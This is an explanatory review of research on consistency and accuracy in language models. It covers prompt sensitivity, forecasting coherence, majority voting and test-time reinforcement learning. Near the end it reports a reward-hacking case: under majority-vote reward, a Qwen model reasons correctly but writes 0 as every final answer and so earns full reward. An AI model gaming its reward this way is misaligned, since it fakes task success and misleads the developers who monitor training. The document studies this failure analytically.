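In the Vanguard data, consistent answers were much more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. With a weak model, consistent answers are sometimes no more likely to be right.

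*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical question sets, with each question prompted in five styles: the original wording, formal, simplified, very direct, and a role-play that told the model to answer as a physician. The temperature was zero, so any change in the answers came from the change in style.

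Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was the most consistent on all three sets. It was also the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions.

Gemma 2 gave unanimous answers to 127 questions, and 77 of those answers (61%) were wrong. Its overall error rate, counting the most common answer to each question, was 60%, so a doctor who trusted only the unanimous answers would have done no better than one who trusted the most common answer to every question.

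Meta's Llama 3.2 gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the MedQA questions, but it got 49% right, compared with 40% for Gemma 2. With 200 questions, that accuracy gap is borderline and could be due to chance (p = 0.051). Llama's lead on the other two question sets was larger and clearly statistically significant.

Other small models had the opposite problem. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini got 48% of the MedQA questions right in the direct style and 26.5% in the role-play. The study cut off every response after ten tokens, so none of the models could reason at length before answering. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about larger systems that do.

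The eye-chart study showed that commercial systems make consistent errors too. Reasoning removed much of one system's systematic error but introduced a new one in another. When Wasif and colleagues ran each system in a slower Thinking mode, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 64.4% and GROK's from 64.1% to 96.6%. GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, and 80% of its errors in that mode were the answer "up".

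Claude's results also depended on how people accessed it. In the chat application's Fast mode, it got none of the letters right on the chart that pointed up. Through the interface for programmers, with the fuller of the two prompts, it got all of them right. The two routes may differ in how they process images, what hidden instructions they add and which version of the model they run, and the study doesn't show which of these mattered. A consistent error can evidently come from a product rather than its underlying model.

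### Accuracy and consistency across 34 models

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave all the versions to 34 models. On average, a model gave the same answer to every version for 70% to 85% of the questions.

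Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but positively (0.79) among larger models. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat their answers because they don't process the question well enough for its wording to affect their output. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are also wrong most often.

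Their accuracy table suggests that some models always chose the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent however the questions were worded. Four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six benchmarks (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%), and two others each differ from these by one point on one benchmark. Such similar scores would be very unlikely if the models' answers depended on the questions. But if all six models always chose the same option number, their accuracy would be the share of questions for which that option is correct.

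This would account for both correlations. A model that always picks the first option is fully consistent but only about 25% accurate, and a model that is always right is also fully consistent. Models in between answer some questions correctly every time and give varying answers to others. Consistency plotted against accuracy therefore forms a U shape, which Lunardi and colleagues also see in their data. Many of the small models are on the left arm of the U and the large ones on the right. Size may matter only because larger models tend to be more accurate.

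A model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same when questions are reworded, even if its results on individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the meaning was exactly the same as the original's. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings, and up to 47% of question sets contained conflicting results.

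Average accuracy can hide changes on individual questions, as it did for GPT-3.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right when scored by its majority result across the wordings, but its result changed on 21.8% of the questions. Too few answers were right to account for all of those changes, so some must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which the study counts separately.

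The Vanguard study and this one are compatible, since a model can repeat most of its errors and still vary its answers on a fifth of the questions. They also count different things. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues record only whether an answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so a model that moves from one wrong answer to another looks stable. The studies also tested different models, and none of the 13 is as recent as GPT-5.5.

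### Models that judge their own output

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* makes the stronger claim that consistent models are *more* prone to mistakes. It measures consistency with 12 tests, in which a model produces something with a certain property and then judges whether the property is there.

In one test, the model has to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. The paper's example is a question asking which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, with the answer "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3." The model then has to judge whether this reasoning is incomplete. If it answers yes, the test counts it as consistent. Since a coin flip would also agree half the time on yes/no tests, the researchers adjust the score:

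(agreement rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate).

Ten models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples of a concept. They averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance, on the test of incomplete reasoning.

*The Consistency Dilemma* then compared these scores with a list of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which collected 3,390 mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had reproduced. Medical experts validated 215 of them. Across nine models and 49 medical concepts, more consistent models repeated more of the validated mistakes, after allowing for their accuracy on ordinary medical questions. An increase in consistency of one standard deviation (0.21) went with roughly 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

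The statistical support is weak. Within individual models, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The association appears only when the nine models are compared with one another, and they could differ in many ways besides consistency. It is significant in that comparison (p = 0.036), but not if the test of incomplete reasoning is left out (p = 0.24).

The tests may also be measuring a tendency to say "yes". In ten of the twelve, "yes" is the answer that counts as consistent, even when the question is whether the reasoning is wrong, so a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from consistency. A model that readily agrees with whatever it is shown might well miss warning signs in a medical conversation too, and that would produce the reported association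 without any "dilemma".

The list of mistakes may also be biased, since two of the models that supplied it were then tested on it. This should have made GPT-5 do badly, yet it was among the three best performers in the original study, so the bias can't fully explain the results. Overall, the paper gives good reason to doubt that a model's consistency protects it from mistakes, but much weaker reason to think that consistency makes mistakes more likely.

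### Random failures on longer tasks

All these studies use short questions or single images. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what happens when models reason for longer and take more actions. Their worry is about powerful future systems, which might fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To tell the two apart, they run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias and variance. They call the random share "incoherence":

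incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

For a task that a model simply passes or fails, this has an intuitive meaning. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the chance of passing. The bias is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). The two parts of the error add up to

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p,

and dividing the variance by this total leaves p. So incoherence on one task is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed. Over many tasks, it is the chance that a model which has just failed would succeed if it tried again.

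Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Model size had mixed effects, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove erratic behaviour.

Incoherence can rise even when random error falls. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1 in a better model, incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

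The Princeton results from the previous section show the same pattern. Outcome consistency depends on p(1 − p), so incoherence can be calculated from it after correcting for the small number of runs. On GAIA, incoherence is about 6% for Claude 3 Haiku, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-5.5. After a failure, a second attempt rarely works for Claude 3 Haiku but works about a third of the time for GPT-5.5. Most of GPT-5.5's failures on GAIA would still happen again.

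Longer tasks can raise the share of failures that are random, even if the model gets the same facts wrong. Suppose a model always fails 5 of 100 tasks because they depend on a fact it has wrong. On the other 95, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that ruins the task. If the tasks take 10 steps, the model will on average fail about one of the 95, and five of its six failures will be consistent. If they take 300 steps, it will fail about 25 of the 95, and only five of its 30 failures will be consistent.

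*The Hot Mess of AI* and the Vanguard study are therefore compatible. A model has few chances to make a random mistake on the Vanguard questions, so a larger share of its errors should come from things it consistently gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues also change the wording, whereas Hägele and colleagues repeat the same task, so that differences between answers come from the model's own randomness.

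Extra steps may not always make errors more random. Within the Vanguard data, consistent errors were most common on FinQA, where the model has to work through a calculation. However, these calculations are short compared with an agent's task, and mistakes in the answer key could have inflated the rate on FinQA.

### Why the same error recurs

The simplest cause is false information in the training data. A language model learns to predict this text, so if a misconception appears in it more often than the truth, the model may assign a higher probability to the wrong answer. Rewording the question won't help if people repeat the misconception in every wording.

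At a temperature of zero, a model will give the same wrong answer every time even if it only slightly prefers that answer. If the same model picks the wrong one of two answers 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so five times in a row in only about one case in five.

Different companies' models can pick up the same misconceptions because they learn from much of the same public text. Some also learn directly from other models. Gemma 2 was trained partly by distillation, which means imitating a larger "teacher" model, and Hariprasad suggests that it may have copied the teacher's mistakes along with its confidence. The study didn't give the teacher the same questions or test this idea in any other way.

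Models also fall back on a default when they can't work out the answer. Wasif and colleagues think this is why Gemini and GROK so often reported that the letter E pointed right. Nearly every E in ordinary text points right, so that guess is usually correct except on an eye chart. Always choosing the same option in a multiple-choice test is a cruder default.

A model may also repeat a wrong answer because it overlooks part of the question. When Zhang and colleagues negated the questions, which changes the right answer, 6.3% of GPT-5.5's observations were consistent errors, compared with 0.2% of Claude's. The researchers suggest that these errors may come from missing the negation rather than a false belief about finance.

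Testers can separate some of these causes by choosing what to vary. Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer options in their original order, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options in one of their ten tests and compared the content of the answers rather than their letters. A model that always picked the first option would have looked inconsistent there, because a different answer would have come first each time. That test still found 136 consistent errors, which a preference for one position can't explain.

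## What agreement between answers can and cannot prove

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may all be wrong. Comparing answers can therefore reveal errors without an answer key, but it can't show that the model makes none. Agreement is still evidence of correctness when a model's mistakes tend to differ from one another, but a tester needs some questions with known answers to find out whether they do.

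### Checking answers that nobody can verify

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to test systems whose answers people can't verify, either because the system is better than any human or because the outcome lies in the future. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. Nobody knew in 2023 who would win the 2026 World Cup, but a team can't win it without getting through the group stage. If a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group, at least one of those numbers would have to be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

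Chess programs are a good test case because the best ones play far better than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected 200,000 random positions of this kind and compared the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of cases, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Letting the program search eight times as many moves before each evaluation cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random testing did, so a low count may only mean that the search was inadequate.

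A low count can also come from a simple rule. The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with better or worse criminal records. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass every one of these checks. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers think the rate was low because each case contained only a few facts, which made it easy to follow a simple rule, and they note that such decisions needn't be legally correct.

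Improving consistency on one kind of question doesn't guarantee an improvement on another. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its probabilities for an event and its opposite became more consistent. The share of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions where paraphrases got probabilities more than 20 points apart rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

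### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

A forecast of 60% for rain and 41% for no rain is inconsistent, but much less so than 60% and 60%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference by treating the model's probabilities as prices and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them, a practice known as arbitrage.

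In their market, a trader who moves the price of an event from a to b receives ln(b/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't. Negative amounts are losses. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and the trader moves both prices to 0.5. One of the two events will happen and the other won't. The trader loses 18 cents on the event that happens, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18, and gains 22 cents on the other, because ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. That leaves a profit of 4 cents whatever the weather. For any probabilities p for an event and q for its opposite, the formula is

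guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The guaranteed profit is zero whenever p + q = 1, so a trader can't be sure of profiting from a forecast of 1% for rain and 99% for no rain, even during a monsoon, when rain is very likely. The measure also penalises the same error in the sum more heavily when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 sum to 1.10, and 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

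### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used questions with known outcomes and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the actual outcomes. Lower scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

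| What has to hold | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models tend to be better at everything, as the researchers point out. A model's error rate on MMLU, an exam unrelated to forecasting, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly.

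Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. The researchers note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of them, but working through all ten rules shows that this forecaster passes seven. It fails the conditional rule in the top row of the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. It also fails the version of that rule for three events, and the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A). These three are among the four checks that correlated best with accuracy, averaged over the two sets of questions. With only ten checks this could be chance, but it makes sense that a check is more informative when a forecaster can't pass it by always answering 50%.

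Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy on a narrower task. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. In one forecast, the chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation was 0.40, the chance of a rise of up to one was 0.38, and the chance of one or the other was 0.82. A trader could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, by buying bets on the two parts for 0.78 and selling a bet on the whole for 0.82.

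The models that were harder to exploit were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. But a large gap in consistency could correspond to a very small gap in accuracy. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy.

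The results also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Adding a relevant news headline made the main model's forecasts much less consistent, although a good forecaster should be able to use or ignore the extra information. Irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold. The choice of questions matters too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks. One is that a model shouldn't, for example, rate Bitcoin more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days.

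### Making a forecaster more consistent

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the consistent prices that their imaginary trader would set. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy.

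In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to correct forecasts from a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. For each question, they generated related questions, such as its opposite, and then revised the forecasts together.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | 100% |
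| Have an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts | 4.0% worse | 100% |
| Average ten runs | 6.6% better | 42–53% |
| Have a specially trained model reconcile the forecasts | 9.3% better | 83–86% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, yet one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. Its advantage probably came more from the information it used than from consistency. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on actual outcomes as well as consistency, and gave it the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

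### Why some consistent forecast is always better

Philosophers and statisticians call probabilities coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. A coherent forecast of 0.5 for each is more accurate in both cases, with a total of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller squared error in every possible outcome. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) illustrates the result with a diagram.

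We can plot each forecast as a point, with the probability of rain on the horizontal axis and the probability of no rain on the vertical axis. The perfect forecast is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. All coherent forecasts lie on the line between these two points. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the point that matches the actual weather.

Moving a forecast that is off the line straight to the nearest point on the line reduces its squared distance from each end by the square of the distance moved, by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, moving the forecast (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the error by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 whether or not it rains.

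This guarantee applies to very few coherent forecasts. A coherent forecast beats the incoherent pair (0.6, 0.6) whether or not it rains only if its probability of rain is between about 0.49 and 0.51. A forecast of 0.05 for rain and 0.95 for no rain is also coherent, but if it rains its error is 0.95² + 0.95², or about 1.8, more than three times that of the incoherent pair. If it stays dry, its error is only 0.005. On average, this forecast does better than the incoherent pair in places where it rains on fewer than about 29% of days, and worse in wetter places. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

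Incoherence sets a minimum on how badly calibrated a forecaster is. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain every day. Exactly one of the two forecasts comes true each day, so their 60% forecasts are right 50% of the time, and an observer can work this out without knowing the weather. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops general bounds on calibration error from incoherence. Such bounds cannot reveal miscalibration in a coherent forecaster, who may still be badly calibrated.

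### Is incoherence a fault in itself?

De Finetti's argument involved people who pay a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Critics replied that losing money is a practical problem and has no bearing on whether a belief is true. Joyce tried to answer them by replacing money with accuracy. He argued that, on any reasonable measure of accuracy, for every incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

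In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, the philosopher Patrick Maher rejects two of Joyce's six conditions for a reasonable measure of accuracy and argues that Joyce's proof fails without them. His counterexample is absolute error, the distance between a probability and the truth. By this measure, probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain have a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains. The coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 has the same total error, and no coherent pair has a lower one both when it rains and when it doesn't.

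Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, replies that absolute error rewards absurd beliefs. Suppose someone gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6. The absolute error is 5/6 for the face that comes up and 1/6 for each of the other five, which totals 1.67. Someone who gives every face a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, despite being certain that the die will land on none of its faces. Squared error correctly ranks the first person as more accurate, with a total of 0.83 against 1.

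This is a good reason to reject absolute error, but it also shows how much the argument depends on the choice of measure. In the same paper, Joyce accepts that some of his original conditions were poorly justified and proves a version of the result that requires weaker ones.

Another objection, from Aaron Bronfman, is that each reasonable measure of accuracy might favour a different coherent replacement for an incoherent person's beliefs, so there may be no single replacement that is better by every measure. Joyce compares this to having two theories of well-being. Under one, a Bostonian would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, and under the other the reverse is true, so the Bostonian can't conclude that moving to Australia would help. Joyce replies that incoherent people are still in a worse position than coherent ones, because they know that every reasonable measure ranks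 some alternative above their own beliefs. The objection also matters less for a benchmark, because its designers have to choose one scoring rule.

A similar argument applies to answers given without probabilities. Suppose a right answer earns R points and a wrong one loses W, with W greater than R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* considers someone who believes two statements that can't both be true. They score R − W if one is true and −2W if neither is. Both scores are below zero, so suspending judgement on both statements, which scores zero, is certain to be better.

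### Voting on the most common answer

Agreement can also be used to choose an answer. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through the same question several times and returns its most common final answer. The premise, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a hard problem has several routes to its one right answer, while errors lead to different answers.

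Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* that voting reduces errors only if the answers are at least partly independent. The model's most frequent answer must also be correct, because taking more samples only makes it clearer which answer is most frequent.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each of which it gets right 35% of the time. On the first, one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time and four others share the remaining 20%. On the second, the errors are spread evenly over 13 wrong answers.

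| | Popular wrong answer | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35% | 35% |
| Most common wrong answer | 45% | 5% |
| Chance that one sample is right | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that a vote of 100 is right | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance that a vote of 1,000 is right | 0.02% | Practically 100% |
| Chance that two samples agree | 33.5% | 15.5% |

Accuracy on single runs does not distinguish the two questions, but two samples are more than twice as likely to agree on the one where voting fails. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would therefore trust the model more on that question.

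Voting can still raise a model's overall score. If a benchmark had 60 questions where the model's errors were scattered and 40 where it gave one wrong answer more often than the right one, single runs would get 35% right, and taking the most common answer from a very large number of runs would get 60%. But voting would get those 40 questions wrong nearly every time, while a single run would get about a third of them right.

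Using information besides the vote count can sometimes make the right answer win. Parascandolo and colleagues give less weight to answers that follow longer reasoning, because longer reasoning is more often wrong. At their initial setting, an answer counts for 0.73 of a vote if its reasoning is one standard deviation shorter than average, and 0.27 if it is one standard deviation longer. In the example with the popular wrong answer, the right answer would win a vote among many sampled answers if its average weight were more than 29% higher than the wrong answer's, since 45/35 is 1.29.

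This method beat plain voting in tests on eight datasets and 11 models. However, it still depends partly on the majority, because it adjusts its weights by assuming that the most common answer is correct. It could therefore adjust them wrongly on a set of questions where popular answers are usually wrong.

### Using disagreement to detect errors

Several methods treat disagreement between answers as a sign that an answer may be wrong. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original response. If a model invents a person's date of birth, it will probably invent a different one next time.

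Semantic entropy, also from 2023, first groups answers that have the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, the measure of spread that Zhang and colleagues used to score consistency:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

In the voting example, entropy is 1.33 for the question with a popular wrong answer and 2.31 for the one with scattered errors. A detector based on entropy would flag the scattered question first, even though a large vote would get that question right. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time, entropy would be zero and the detector would not flag the question.

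Zhang and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on these repeated mistakes, which Tan's group calls self-consistent errors. Detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on them. This can happen because some right answers vary between runs. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time on 80% of the questions it gets right, and its answers vary on the other 20%. A detector is given one right answer and one self-consistent error, both picked at random, and has to flag the error. In 80% of cases both answers are equally consistent, so the detector chooses at random. In the other 20% it wrongly flags the right answer, because that answer varies. It therefore identifies the error only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

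More samples from the same model won't help with these errors. A second model can help if it makes different mistakes, but GPT-5.5 and Claude made many of the same ones on the Vanguard questions. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which confident errors recurred across models from different companies.

Asking a model to judge the answers has a similar weakness. Krumdick and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge that shares a model's misconception is therefore likely to approve the model's wrong answer.

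Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of answers against known correct ones before relying on agreement in a new field. In their data, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong. At that rate, a tester who checked 200 consistent answers to separate questions would expect to find about 12 errors, and their estimate of the error rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to show whether consistent answers are often wrong, but not to certify a system that must almost never fail.

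## Training models to agree with themselves

Voting at answer time doesn't change the model, but developers can also train a model on its own votes by rewarding every answer that matches the most common one. This majority-vote reward needs no answer key and often raises accuracy, but it can also turn a mistake the model makes fairly often into one it makes every time.

### How majority-vote reward works

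In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually come from an answer key. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues replaced the key with a vote and called the method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because it can train a model on the very questions of a test. Each round has four steps:

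1. The model answers the same question many times, typically 16 to 64.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded answer more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

In the question from the section on voting, a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers 20% of the time. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of the rewarded answer by e (about 2.72) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

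| | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After one update | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| After two updates | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| After three updates | 94% | 4% | 2% |

After two updates, the chance that two samples agree has risen from 33.5% to about 75%, while accuracy has fallen from 35% to 9%. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

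If the right answer starts at 45% and the popular wrong one at 35%, the same arithmetic gives accuracies of 69%, 86% and 94%. The method makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is right.

As with voting at answer time, average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on some questions. If the right answer is the most common one on 60 questions out of 100 and a wrong answer is the most common on the other 40, overall accuracy rises from 41% to 49% after one update and 55% after two, while the model gives the right answer less and less often on those 40 questions.

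### The gains in accuracy

Majority-vote reward has produced large gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports results from the original TTRL work, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Other groups have since repeated the method. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three models and four maths tests. Average accuracy rose from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test.

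Two other papers compare majority-vote reward with training on an answer key. The first two rows below come from *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), and the other three from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). AIME is an American maths competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model and test | Training questions | Before | Majority vote | Answer key |
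|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | The test itself | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | The test itself | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Other questions | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Other questions | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Other questions | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

In the AIME row, the model trained with the answer key scored far higher than the one trained with majority voting, but the comparison is unfair because the first model saw the test questions with their answers and could memorise them. Its 62.7% is therefore a ceiling, not a measure of how much maths it learned. When the training questions were different from the test questions, majority voting did about as well as the answer key, but both gains were small, so a difference between them would have been hard to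 detect.

### When the wrong answer takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* includes a proof that generalises the example above. If training keeps rewarding the most frequent answer to a question, the probability that the model gives the answer it initially favoured approaches 1. If that answer is wrong, the model still ends up receiving full reward.

The proof treats each question in isolation and assumes that the favoured answer wins every vote. It also leaves out the penalty that many training methods impose for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/λ). At λ = 1, the share in the example would rise from 45% to no more than 69%. In practice the penalty is often very weak. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, set λ to 0.001,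 which allows the share to reach almost exactly 100%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also warns that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later saw something very similar when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote reward. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. They print two responses from update 846, one to a problem about a sugar solution, whose answer is 68.4 grams, and one to a problem about a rotating body. In both, the reasoning leads to the right answer, but the model then writes 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

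The 45/35/20 example doesn't explain this failure, because 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to the sugar question at the start. A more plausible explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a habit that is rewarded on some questions spreads to others. An answer that can be given to any question is also the easiest to agree on.

Majority voting helped only one of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths even as its reward rose, although the same model improved in the studies above. One possible reason is that Rahman and colleagues removed the questions a model always got right and spread the rest evenly over levels of difficulty, which left many questions that the majority was likely to get wrong. They also trained for longer than it takes for early gains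 to appear.

In a milder version of the problem, agreement keeps rising after accuracy has stopped. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster when they trained with majority voting than with an answer key. Accuracy levelled off at around update 125, once that share was near its maximum. Accuracy had still nearly tripled, so this run is evidence that the method has a limit rather than evidence of a collapse.

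### The correct-answer extinction window

Lin and colleagues followed individual questions through training to find changes that the averages don't show. Across three models and two tests, the models could already solve 44.5% of the questions and kept solving them. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, while their answers got worse on 21.6%.

The results depend heavily on the model. On MATH-500, answers got worse on 53.8% of questions for Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Before training, Qwen3-4B reliably answered 74.4% of the questions correctly, so most of its votes rewarded correct answers.

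Many of the "degraded" questions, which Lin and colleagues describe as having gone from correct to incorrect, must be ones that Llama still sometimes gets right, unless the degradation and accuracy figures come from different points in training. The degraded questions make up 53.8% of MATH-500, so if Llama had completely lost the right answer on all of them, its accuracy could not exceed 46.2%. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after training.

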